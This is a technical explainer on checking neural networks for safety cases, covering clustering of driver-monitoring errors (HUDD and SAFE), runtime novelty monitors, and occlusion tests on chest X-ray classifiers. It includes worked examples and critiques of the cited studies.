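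The theorem describes the worst case, and results for trained networks may be better. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory does not rule this out. They give one average-case result, for a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, where the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the actual slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks and 20 test examples for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of them. Integrated gradients usually did better with a baseline of minimum values, like the one Jia and colleagues used, than with zeros (the average of each feature in the tabular data). Even with minimum values, it was often close to guessing. On some tabular tasks, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, every method was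 close to guessing.

They advise defining the question and then testing it directly by changing the input and running the model again. They calculate how many runs are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Suppose age can shift by 5% of its range, an effect of 0.01 on the output would matter, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five randomly chosen ages detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. If the output can change ten times as fast, 57 ages give a probability of 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and their own example with ten features needs roughly 20,000 runs.

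Adding this to the weaning network's safety case would take little work. The developers could replace the inference from a near-zero score with a claim about the output, for example that changing a patient's age by up to five years never changes the recommendation in the test set. For gender, one extra run per record would show whether changing it alters the recommendation. They would still have to choose how large an age change to test and defend that choice to the clinicians.

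## Grouping a driver-monitoring network's errors by heatmap

A network can make thousands of errors in a single test, too many for engineers to study an explanation of each. IEE, a supplier of car sensors, develops networks that monitor the driver through a camera on the instrument panel. One of them classifies the direction of the driver's gaze, and it misclassified 5,371 images in testing. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, developed with IEE, that groups such errors by likely cause, so that engineers need to look at only a few images from each group. The method is called HUDD, for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks). A heatmap is a grid of attribution scores, one for each pixel or for each neuron inside the network.

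The evaluation of HUDD covered six networks. Four analyse simulator-generated images of faces to determine, respectively, gaze (eight directions), drowsiness (eyes open or closed), head pose (nine positions) and face landmarks (27 points that outline the eyes, nose, mouth and brows). The other two use real photographs, one to detect eyeglasses and the other to recognise traffic signs.

### A rare condition behind a high average

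The gaze network was right on 95.95% of its 132,630 test images. The simulator varied the head's horizontal angle from 160° (turned fully right) to 220° (turned fully left). At either extreme, one eye is barely visible and the network may misread the gaze, but few test images show a head turned that far.

If the simulator chose each of the 61 whole degrees equally often, the two extreme angles would make up 3.3% of the images. A network that misread all of these images but was right on 99% of the rest would still have an accuracy of about 96%, even though it failed whenever a driver turned to look out of a side window.

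Under the car-safety standard ISO/PAS 21448, engineers may use accuracy targets, but these are not sufficient. Engineers therefore also look through the misclassified images for common features. With thousands of images, they can easily overlook a condition that appears in only a few.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

HUDD makes its heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the network's score for the class it chose and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. In a fully connected layer, the relevance of neuron i is

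$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{a_i\,w_{il}^{+}}{\sum_m a_m\,w_{ml}^{+}}\,R_l$$

Here a is a neuron's activation (its output value), w⁺ is a connection's weight if that weight is positive and 0 otherwise, and l runs over the neurons in the next layer. Each of those neurons distributes its relevance in proportion to the positive contributions it received.

A toy network shows the calculation. Its three inputs, for the pupil, the eyelid and the cheek, each have the value 1. Hidden neuron A computes 3 × pupil + eyelid − cheek, which is 3. Hidden neuron B computes eyelid + cheek, which is 2. The score for "looking top left" is 2A + B, which is 8.

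1. Of the 8 points, 6 came from A and 2 from B, so these are their relevances.
2. A received 3 from the pupil and 1 from the eyelid. It therefore passes 4.5 of its 6 points to the pupil and 1.5 to the eyelid. The cheek gets nothing from A because its weight is negative.
3. B received equal amounts from the eyelid and the cheek, so each gets 1 point.
4. The totals are 4.5 for the pupil, 2.5 for the eyelid and 1 for the cheek, which add up to 8.

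The cheek's relevance score is misleading. If we set the cheek to 0, A rises to 4, B falls to 1 and the output rises from 8 to 9. The cheek was lowering the output, but the rule ignores negative weights and so gives it positive relevance. Such heatmaps can still be useful for grouping errors, which only requires that similar errors produce similar heatmaps. They are less suitable for explaining why the network made an error. Randomisation tests, described in the section on chest X-rays, are one way to check whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

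LRP also provides a heatmap for every internal layer. The heatmap for the toy network's hidden layer is (6, 2). HUDD groups errors by these internal heatmaps because inner layers tend to filter out irrelevant detail such as the background. The gaze network uses the AlexNet design, in which one inner layer's heatmap has 43,264 entries and a later layer's has 4,096.

### From heatmaps to clusters

HUDD first rescales the heatmaps of each layer so that the lowest value across all the misclassified images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then measures the straight-line distance between every pair of heatmaps. Suppose three misclassified images have the hidden-layer heatmaps (6, 2), (5, 2) and (2, 6). After rescaling, these are (1, 0), (0.75, 0) and (0, 1). The first two are 0.25 apart, while the third is 1.41 from the first and 1.25 from the second.

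Hierarchical clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. HUDD always merges the pair whose merger adds the least variance within clusters, so here it joins the first two images and then adds the third.

To choose the number of clusters, HUDD calculates the average distance between images within each cluster, weights these averages by cluster size, and divides their sum by the number of clusters. The result is 0.97 for one cluster, 0.08 for two and 0 for three. Two is the sensible choice because adding a third lowers the result by only 0.08. With thousands of images, the curve of these results is smoother, and HUDD uses a standard algorithm to find where it flattens out.

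HUDD repeats this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest value. This can favour layers with fewer neurons, because distances can be larger in layers with more. After rescaling, two heatmaps with 43,264 entries can be up to 208 apart, compared with 64 for two heatmaps with 4,096 entries. Dividing by the number of clusters also favours layers with more clusters. The selected layer may therefore not have the most coherent clusters.

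In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, the same research group (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes another weakness. Only a small proportion of a layer's neurons may matter for a given error, and the many tiny differences among the others can add up and blur the clusters.

### What engineers would see

The table gives the results for all six networks. The share of errors to inspect is based on engineers looking at five images per cluster, which for the gaze network means 80 of 5,371 errors.

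| Network | Accuracy | Errors | Clusters | Share of errors to inspect | Clusters that match a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 86.66% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 506 | 14 | 13.82% | 57.14% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 88.24% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | Not assessed |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | Not assessed |
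| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | Not assessed |

The landmark network has so many clusters because HUDD processed seven parts of the face separately. IEE's engineers thought the task was complex enough to justify the extra inspection.

Fahmy and colleagues left a user study of HUDD for future work, so the saving in effort is an estimate. The best evidence for inspecting five images per cluster comes from a questionnaire that Attaoui and colleagues gave to 19 PhD students. When shown five images from a cluster, 89% picked the correct common feature from a list, compared with 84% for ten images and 74% for fifteen, although these differences could be due to chance. The clusters came from a method other than HUDD, and an engineer at work would have no list to choose from.

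Some of the gaze clusters are easy to interpret. In two of them the pupil is barely visible, and in two others the gaze is close to the boundary between two directions. Another contains images of eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network has no class. The network classified some of these images as "top centre" and others as "top left", but HUDD grouped them because their heatmaps were similar.

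*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) sorts such causes by the remedy they need. More training images can help with borderline angles, or with unusual combinations such as a face turned left with the eyes looking right. The network needs a new output class for eyes that look straight ahead. Implausible face positions are a fault of the simulator.

### How well the clusters match causes

To judge the clusters objectively, Fahmy and colleagues used the simulator's record of the parameters it had used to make each image. They listed parameter values likely to cause errors, such as head angles of 160° and 220° or gaze angles on the boundary between two classes. A cluster matched a plausible cause if at least one of these parameters varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all the errors, and the cluster's average for that parameter was close to a listed value.

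An angle counts as "close" to a listed value if it is within a quarter of the interval to the next listed value. This is generous, because it applies at both ends and so half of every interval qualifies. A cluster with an average head angle of 174° would count as a match for a head turned fully right, although 174° is only 16° from the middle of the range. A cluster with a narrow but arbitrary range of head angles would pass about half the time.

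The 86.66% for gaze is 13 of 15 clusters, but the paper lists 16 elsewhere. With all 16, the share would be 81% or 88%, depending on whether the missing cluster counts towards it.

Some clusters that failed the test still look informative. Two head-pose clusters consist of faces with visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Several drowsiness clusters show narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no simulator setting controls. A drowsiness monitor that fails on narrow eyes could fail for some drivers on every journey.

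Attaoui and colleagues later checked how many of the listed values had their own cluster. HUDD's clusters covered 71% of them for gaze, 50% for drowsiness and 60% for head pose, and the embedding-based method in the next section covered more. In their gaze example, HUDD had a cluster for heads turned right (160°) but none for heads turned left (220°), so an engineer who relied on the clusters would not have learned about the second group. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's claim that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error.

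### Choosing images for retraining

The clusters also help engineers decide which new images to label. They first collect or simulate a large pool of unlabelled images. HUDD computes a heatmap for each and assigns the image to the cluster that contains the most similar error. Every image has a nearest cluster, even if the network classifies it correctly, so HUDD limits how many each cluster can take:

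$$U_i = N \times s \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

N is the number of test images, s is a fraction set by the labelling budget (0.3 in the experiments), and the last term is the cluster's share of all errors. For the gaze network, the first three terms give about 1,611 images. A cluster with a tenth of the errors would receive 161 of those images. Engineers actually labelled 1,615 images from a pool of 72,500.

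HUDD then duplicates images at random until all the clusters are the same size (262 images each for gaze), so a rare cause of error carries as much weight in retraining as a common one. The network trains again from its existing weights on these images and the original training set.

For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues retrained each network with the same number of labelled images chosen at random. In a second baseline, they kept only the random images the network had misclassified. The table shows the better of the two baselines for each network, averaged over ten runs.

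| Network | Before | After HUDD | Gain (points) | Best baseline | HUDD's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 96.23% | 0.28 | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 94.41% | 6.38 | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 24.06 | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 30.24 | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 12.92 | 96.67% | 0.37 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 11.38 | 92.73% | 0.30 |

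Most of the gain comes from having more images. The landmark network improved by 30.24 points with HUDD and by 28.84 points with random images alone. Like the head-pose network, it had been trained on only six simulated faces, and the new images added two more.

HUDD's lead may also be partly due to how it was tested. HUDD chose retraining images that resembled errors in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on that same test set. The baselines did not have this advantage. Overall accuracy also cannot show whether retraining fixed errors in a rare condition, such as a fully turned head, because rare cases have little effect on it.

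Results on real faces are mixed. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) retrained three networks with simulated images selected by HUDD and tested them on real images. Accuracy fell by 0.11 points for face landmarks and by 5.85 points for one head-pose network, but rose by 9.62 points for another head-pose network, whose images came from a more realistic simulator. Retraining with random images gave worse results in all three cases. Engineers who retrain with simulated images therefore need to test on real ones before they count retraining as a countermeasure.

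### From a cluster to a safety-analysis entry

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers use a cluster in a safety analysis. Each cause of error is a scenario in which the network is likely to fail. Engineers use their knowledge of the system to estimate how likely the scenario is, judge its effect on safety and choose countermeasures.

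One cluster contains heads turned fully to one side. The hazard is that a driver looks away from the road and the system gives no warning. To estimate the likelihood, engineers need a precise description of the scenario, which five similar pictures do not provide. They also cannot tell from the pictures whether the turned head causes the errors, because HUDD displays no correctly classified images for comparison. The network might read many turned heads correctly and fail only when there is also a shadow on the face.

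Fahmy and colleagues (2022) address both problems with a tool called SEDE. For each cluster, SEDE uses the simulator to generate images with similar heatmaps. It then searches for nearby images that the network gets wrong and, close to those, images that the network gets right. A rule-learning algorithm compares the two sets and produces a readable condition for failure, such as the head turning by more than 50.34°.

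They tested the rules on 500 new simulated images per cluster. Accuracy was significantly lower than on random images for 25 of the 26 clusters. One head-pose network was right on 87.0% of random images, but on only 6.2% to 79.8% of the images that fitted a rule. The rules predicted new errors, which is stronger evidence than a feature shared by old ones. The 26 clusters exclude five for which SEDE could not generate suitable images. One of these five may involve jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

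With a rule of this kind, engineers can estimate exposure from recordings of real drivers. The size of the cluster is no guide, since it depends on how often the simulator generated the condition. Suppose the recordings show drivers with their heads turned beyond the limit for 2% of the time, and the network misreads 60% of such images. The gaze reading would then be wrong for this reason during 1.2% of driving time, or about 43 seconds in every hour. With these invented figures, the entry could look like this:

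| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Head turned fully to one side, with one eye barely visible | Images in the cluster and the rule learned from them |
| Likelihood | Wrong gaze reading for 1.2% of driving time | Recordings of drivers and tests on new images |
| Severity | High if the system takes a distracted driver to be watching the road, lower if it gives a needless warning | Hazard analysis of the whole system |
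| Countermeasure | Retraining with similar images, and a second camera at a different angle | Engineers' judgement, followed by a new test |

An error's severity depends on which wrong answer the network gives. HUDD can put errors with different wrong answers into one cluster, so engineers should separate the missed distractions from the false alarms before rating the cluster's severity. They also have to consider the rest of the system, because a single misread image may be harmless if the system combines several seconds of video before deciding whether to warn the driver.

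Attaoui and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction. A network that checks car seats may often misclassify a child seat with an object in it, but they regard this as a false alarm, not a hazard. As with the fire alarm, though, repeated false alarms are also a hazard, so a frequent error of this kind deserves an entry too.

After retraining or adding a camera, engineers should test the system on new images of fully turned heads. In a safety case, the result would support a sub-claim about this scenario, for example that the system detects distraction at every head angle a driver can reach. The cluster would only be evidence of how the engineers found the problem.

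### Conditions missing from the test

HUDD can group only the errors that a test reveals. If no test image shows a driver in sunglasses, HUDD will produce no cluster for sunglasses, however badly the network handles them. A missing cluster therefore isn't evidence that a condition is safe. Engineers still need other ways to list the conditions a driver may encounter, as well as test images for each condition.

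The method also requires access to the network's internals. Car makers often buy a finished network that they cannot modify to run LRP. This was one reason Attaoui and colleagues looked for a way to group errors from the images alone.

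## Grouping driver-monitoring errors by embedding

Engineers who cannot see inside a network can still compare the images it gets wrong. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this called SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction). SAFE passes each misclassified image through a second network, VGG-16, which was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It discards VGG-16's classification and keeps 512 numbers from inside the network as the image's embedding. Images with similar shapes, edges and textures tend to have similar embeddings. SAFE then shortens the embeddings and clusters them, and engineers inspect about five images from each cluster, as they do with HUDD.

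### How distance forms a cluster

Suppose a driver-monitoring network misclassifies five images, and each image's embedding has only three numbers. The descriptions are included to help the reader, since the numbers in a real embedding are unlabeled.

| Image | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A, dark | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) |
| B, dark | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) |
| C, head turned | (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) |
| D, head turned | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) |
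| E, eyes half closed | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) |

The straight-line distance between A and B is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, and between A and C it is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13. The two dark images are therefore close together and far from the turned heads.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images differ most and drops the rest. Here the third number never changes and the first two always add up to 1, so the images lie on a straight line, and each image's position on that line is enough to preserve every distance. Real embeddings lose some information in this step. SAFE keeps 256 of the 512 dimensions. This was the best size Attaoui and colleagues tried, but also the largest, so a larger one might have done better.

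SAFE clusters the shortened embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. It needs a distance and a minimum number of points. Take a distance of 0.2 and a minimum of two points, counting the image itself:

1. A and B are 0.14 apart, so they form a cluster.
2. C and D are also 0.14 apart and form another.
3. E is 0.28 from B, its nearest neighbour, so DBSCAN leaves it out as noise.

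K-means, a common alternative, assigns every image to the nearest cluster centre. With two clusters, it would put E with A and B, and an engineer looking for what all three share might not think of darkness. DBSCAN can also group a chain of images in which each is close to the next but the two ends are far apart, such as errors showing heads turned by gradually larger angles. K-means would tend to split such a chain. But DBSCAN can also group errors with two different causes if a few images show both.

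SAFE chooses the distance by sorting every image's distance to its nearest neighbour and finding where the values start to climb steeply. It chooses the minimum number of points with the silhouette index, which for one image is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here a is the average distance to the other images in the same cluster, and b is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. For A, a is 0.14 and b is 1.06, so s is 0.87. Values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters.

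For the head-pose network, SAFE selected a distance of 0.9 and a minimum of nine points, which produced 20 clusters from 1,580 errors. Setting the minimum too high can hide rare causes. One cluster in the paper consists of ten images with an eye in an unusual position, and DBSCAN would have discarded them all as noise if the minimum had been above ten. Engineers should therefore look through the noise as well as the clusters.

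Anyone who repeats the analysis should also check how the images are resized. According to the paper, a function that only rearranges an array reduces them from 640 × 480 to 224 × 224 pixels. This is impossible, because such a function keeps all 307,200 pixels and the smaller image has room for only 50,176. Rearranging the pixels would also scramble the picture before it reached VGG-16.

### SAFE compared with HUDD

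Attaoui and colleagues applied SAFE to the six networks from the HUDD study and used that study's criteria to match clusters to plausible causes. Most of the cluster and coverage figures for SAFE are medians of ten runs, while those for HUDD come from a single run.

| Network | Clusters, SAFE / HUDD | Plausible causes covered, SAFE / HUDD | Accuracy after retraining, SAFE / HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
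| Gaze | 25 / 16 | 92% / 71% | 96.74% / 96.23% |
| Drowsiness | 26 / 14 | 64% / 50% | 96.29% / 94.41% |
| Head pose | 24 / 17 | 80% / 60% | 69.58% / 68.13% |
| Face landmarks | 64 / 71 | Not assessed | 79.17% / 75.23% |
| Eyeglasses | 2 / 14 | Not assessed | 97.14% / 97.04% |
| Traffic signs | 9 / 20 | Not assessed | 93.47% / 93.03% |

SAFE covered more causes on all three networks where this could be measured. It also produced more clusters on those networks, which alone raises the chance that some cluster matches a given cause. On the eyeglasses network, it sorted about 820 errors into two clusters, too few to separate many causes.

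SAFE uses far fewer computing resources than HUDD. For the gaze network, extracting SAFE's embeddings took 176 seconds and 74 megabytes, compared with 3,920 seconds and about 79 gigabytes for HUDD's heatmaps.

For retraining, SAFE selects new images close to the dense parts of the clusters. It skips images unlike any known error because they are not expected to improve accuracy on the test set. This is reasonable if the test set represents real use. Otherwise, the rejected images may show a new hazard, and a safety engineer would want some of them labelled too.

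### Testing 99 combinations on known causes

In natural errors, nobody knows the causes for certain. In their later comparison of clustering methods, Attaoui and colleagues therefore created errors with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They used nine alterations:

- a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses drawn on the face
- noise, blur, darkness or shrinking of the whole image
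- an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine, on the rear seat.

Three of the six networks were the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. The other three classified rear-seat occupancy, predicted steering angles and located other cars. Each network received only the alterations that suited it, which gave 29 combinations of network and cause. The researchers mixed the altered images with some natural errors.

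They then tried 99 ways of grouping the errors. There were 11 sources of features:

- four general-purpose networks, each used as it was and after fine-tuning (further training on images from the task)
- HUDD's internal heatmaps
- heatmaps of the input pixels
- an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, with the compressed version serving as the embedding.

They combined each source with PCA, UMAP or no reduction, and with K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN, so 11 × 3 × 3 = 99.

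UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) links each image to its near neighbours, then arranges them in fewer dimensions, here two, so that linked images stay close. HDBSCAN is a version of DBSCAN that tries many distances and keeps the clusters that last over the widest range.

A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common injected cause. If 19 of 20 images are blurred, the purity is 95%. A cause counts as covered if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster, so this cluster covers blur, but it would not if only 17 images were blurred. The table shows averages over the six networks.

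| Features | Reduction | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| HUDD's heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | UMAP | DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |

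VGG-16 with PCA and DBSCAN is closest to the original SAFE, although it keeps ten dimensions instead of 256. It missed almost half the causes, but replacing PCA with UMAP recovered nearly all of them. Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, mainly because it also did best on rare causes.

Fine-tuning did harm because the fine-tuning images contained no injected causes. The networks learned features useful for the task, such as those that distinguish head positions, but lost general features that would have picked out a blurred image.

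### How the heatmaps fared

Attaoui and colleagues suggest that clustering errors by heatmap fails when the cause affects every pixel, as blur does. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, their heatmaps may differ, and the two images end up in different clusters even though blur caused both errors.

The choice of injected causes put heatmaps at a disadvantage. Noise, blur, darkness and shrinking were tested on all six networks, so they make up 24 of the 29 combinations of network and cause. On the natural errors of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of all 99 methods, at 92%. They covered 91% of the plausible causes. VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN had a purity of 87% and covered all the plausible causes. The coverage test was easier for natural errors, because a cause only had to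 be the most common one in a cluster.

The results for injected causes also conflict, and the paper doesn't explain why. For HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN, the detailed results give an average purity of about 66% on the three driver-monitoring networks, but a later summary in the same paper gives 99% for the same networks and causes. The general-purpose embeddings score higher in both places, but only slightly in the summary. This comparison is therefore not a sound reason for a safety engineer to dismiss heatmaps.

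### Similar images and similar processing

SAFE clusters images by their embeddings from VGG-16, a network unrelated to the one that failed. A cluster therefore shows that the failing network made errors on a group of images that look alike. A heatmap or embedding from the failing network describes how that network processed the images.

Suppose a SAFE cluster consists of faces that the network misread in front of a bright window. The glare may have caused the errors. Or the drivers may have been looking at the boundary between two gaze directions, and the window only made the images look alike. The embedding would be the same in either case. It would also stay the same if engineers replaced the failing network, although the set of errors to cluster would change.

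Grouping errors by the failing network's own internal values can bring together images that look different to a person or that led to different wrong answers, as in HUDD's cluster of eyes looking straight ahead. However, this method misses any information the network filters out. For example, if the early layers remove brightness, the values in later layers cannot show that all the errors happened at night.

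To confirm a suspected cause, engineers need to change it and run the network again. The injected errors already meet this standard because the network handled each image correctly before the alteration. For the faces at the window, engineers could darken the window in the misread images and brighten it in correctly classified ones. If the network's classifications did not change, they would need to look for another cause. A safety case would then use the cluster as evidence of where the errors occur and the alteration test as evidence of why.

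### Rare causes and inspection effort

In a further experiment, Attaoui and colleagues varied the number of images per cause at random and called a cause rare if its share of the errors was below the median of 18%. With VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, coverage fell from 100% for frequent causes to 85% for rare ones. With K-means instead of DBSCAN, it fell from 87% to 46%, because K-means spread the images from rare causes across the other clusters.

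No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the errors. But the sets were small, with at most 90 images per cause. Among the gaze network's 5,371 errors, 5% would be 269 images, which might be enough to form a dense region. The 5% limit may therefore not apply to larger sets. Engineers could check this by injecting a known cause into their own data at different rates.

Good coverage came with many duplicate clusters. The recommended method produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause, while K-means on the same embeddings produced 24 clusters for 20 causes. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that inspecting the 174 clusters saves 91% of the effort of looking at every image, assuming that an engineer can watch an animation of a whole cluster as quickly as a single image. If the engineer instead looked at five images per cluster, they would see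 up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, a saving of at least 56%.

Duplicate clusters also affect the safety analysis. Six clusters of blurred images represent one scenario with one likelihood, but listing them separately could make each one look too rare to need a countermeasure.

### What a two-dimensional plot distorts

Engineers often plot embeddings in two dimensions to look for groups by eye. A PCA plot can make different images look alike because it drops the other dimensions. Suppose image F has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). It is 0.4 from A, which is more than the distance between B and E, but a plot of the first two numbers would put A and F at the same point. Any gap in a PCA plot also exists in the full embedding, because dropping dimensions never increases a distance.

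UMAP sets a separate neighbourhood size for each image, based on the distance to its nearest neighbours, so a loose group and a tight one can look equally compact in the plot. Attaoui and colleagues name this loss of density as UMAP's main limitation. UMAP still worked best with DBSCAN, an algorithm based on density. They attribute this to UMAP pulling similar images into compact, well-separated groups, which DBSCAN can easily tell apart.

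The same effect can split errors with one cause into several groups, which may explain some of the duplicate clusters. The width of a gap in a UMAP plot is also a poor measure of how different two groups are. Before including a plot in a safety case, engineers should check the apparent groups against distances in the full embedding and repeat the plot with other settings to see which groups remain.

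### Distance as a warning at runtime

Embeddings can also be useful while a system is running. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a published safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the driving systems to which researchers have applied structured assurance methods. Such a system brakes when a learned model detects a pedestrian, so it needs some protection against images unlike the model's training data. The monitor described here is a simple illustration, not SMIRK's own design.

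Engineers store the embeddings of the training images. For each new image x, the monitor computes the distance to the nearest stored one:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert e(x) - e(x_i) \rVert$$

Here e(x) is the embedding of the new image and e(xᵢ) is the embedding of training image i. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor reports the input as unfamiliar. With A to D as the training images and a threshold of 0.2, it would report E, which is 0.28 from B.

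The threshold determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm. If engineers set it so that 99% of ordinary images pass, a monitor that checks ten images a second would still raise about six false alarms a minute. The monitor could wait for several unfamiliar images in a row before raising an alarm, but this would delay the alarm, and consecutive images are so similar that they often trigger false alarms together.

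The safety case also has to justify what the system does after a warning. Braking hard at every unfamiliar image could cause a rear-end collision. Ignoring the warning could be worse, because the image might show a pedestrian in a carnival costume. Slowing down gently and alerting the driver may be safer, if the driver has time to react.

The choice of embedding matters here too. In the clustering experiments, fine-tuned networks largely lost the ability to separate blurred or dark images from others, so a monitor using one of their embeddings might miss these conditions. A monitor using a general-purpose embedding might instead flag harmless novelties, such as a new billboard. This is an inference from clustering, but engineers could test it by injecting the same alterations and counting how many altered images the monitor flags.

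A model can misclassify an input even when the distance is small. The head-pose network's training and test images came from random settings of the same simulator, yet it misclassified 1,580 of the 2,825 test images. A monitor that accepted 99% of these images as familiar would flag about 28. Even if all 28 were errors, the monitor would accept more than 1,550 other misclassified images. The safety case therefore needs test results for familiar inputs as well as evidence that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones.

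Newer driving systems add inputs that an image monitor does not cover. Yu and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language and runs in a simulator. In one of their examples, a car follows an instruction to reverse without properly assessing the situation and hits a pedestrian. The camera image and the instruction could each be familiar from training even though the combination is dangerous. Their hazard analysis therefore covers instructions together with nine driving situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing. The safety case includes separate claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

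## Covering parts of chest X-rays to see what a classifier uses

Occlusion is the simplest image alteration that can confirm a suspected cause of error. Chest X-rays suit the method because radiologists can say beforehand where the evidence should be. Pneumonia and COVID-19 show up in the lungs, so a classifier whose output depends on a corner of the image is using something other than signs of disease.

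### How occlusion works

To run an occlusion test, an engineer chooses a patch size, a replacement value (such as black) and a stride, which is the distance the patch moves between runs. The network first processes the original image, then one altered copy for each position of the patch. The score for position p is

$$\Delta_p = f(x) - f(x_p)$$

Here f(x) is the output for the original image and f(xₚ) is the output with the patch at position p. A positive score means the covered region had been raising the output.

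Consider a toy classifier for an X-ray with nine regions, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its output is 0.6 times the brightness of the top-right region plus 0.2 times that of each lung. The top-right region contains a white letter and has a brightness of 1. Each lung has a brightness of 0.5, so the output is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. A black patch that covers one region at a time gives these scores:

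| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (letter) |
| Middle | 0.1 (lung) | 0 | 0.1 (lung) |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier depends mostly on the letter. With a mid-grey patch, the letter's score would halve to 0.3, and the lungs would score 0 because the patch matches their brightness. With a white patch, the letter would score 0 and each lung would score −0.1. An engineer who used only white patches would conclude that the letter has no influence.

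A large patch may hide a letter and part of a lung together, while a very small one may leave the letter legible. If the stride is shorter than the patch, the positions overlap and the map becomes finer, but the number of runs grows quickly. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) used images of 320 × 320 pixels with a patch and stride of 40, which gives eight positions in each direction, or 64 runs. With the same patch, a stride of 20 would need 225 runs, and a stride of 1 would need 78,961. A plain gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

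A black square can change the output simply because the input is odd, as masked words in a prompt can. Air appears black on an ordinary X-ray, so a network could treat a black square over a lung as air. Some scanners store images with the colours inverted, and in those images the same square would look like dense tissue. Engineers can reduce the problem by pasting in a patch from another X-ray, or by checking whether patches in random places have the same effect. They can also retrain the network on covered images so that the square is familiar, but the test then measures what a network could learn from the visible part of the image, rather than what the original network uses.

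### Classifiers trained without most of the lungs

In early 2020, most researchers who built COVID-19 classifiers took their positive images from one online repository and their negative images from elsewhere. A network could therefore score well by recognising where an image came from. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) cites a study that reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images and 50 healthy ones. The healthy images came from a collection of children's X-rays, so the network might have reached that accuracy by recognising children.

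To test for such shortcuts, they combined the COVID-19 repository (144 frontal images at the time) with a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the CheXpert collection, and the children's X-rays from Kaggle, a data-science website. They scaled each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels and blacked out a central square of 240, 270 or 300 pixels. The largest square hides up to 69% of the image, including most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet to name the collection each covered image came from. As far as the records allowed, they kept all COVID-19 images uploaded by the same doctor together, so that the network could not recognise a hospital in the test set from its training images.

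The table gives the network's AUC (0.5 is guessing) for separating COVID-19 images from each of the other collections.

| Black square | AUC against NIH | AUC against CheXpert | AUC against Kaggle | COVID-19 images assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 88 of 144 |
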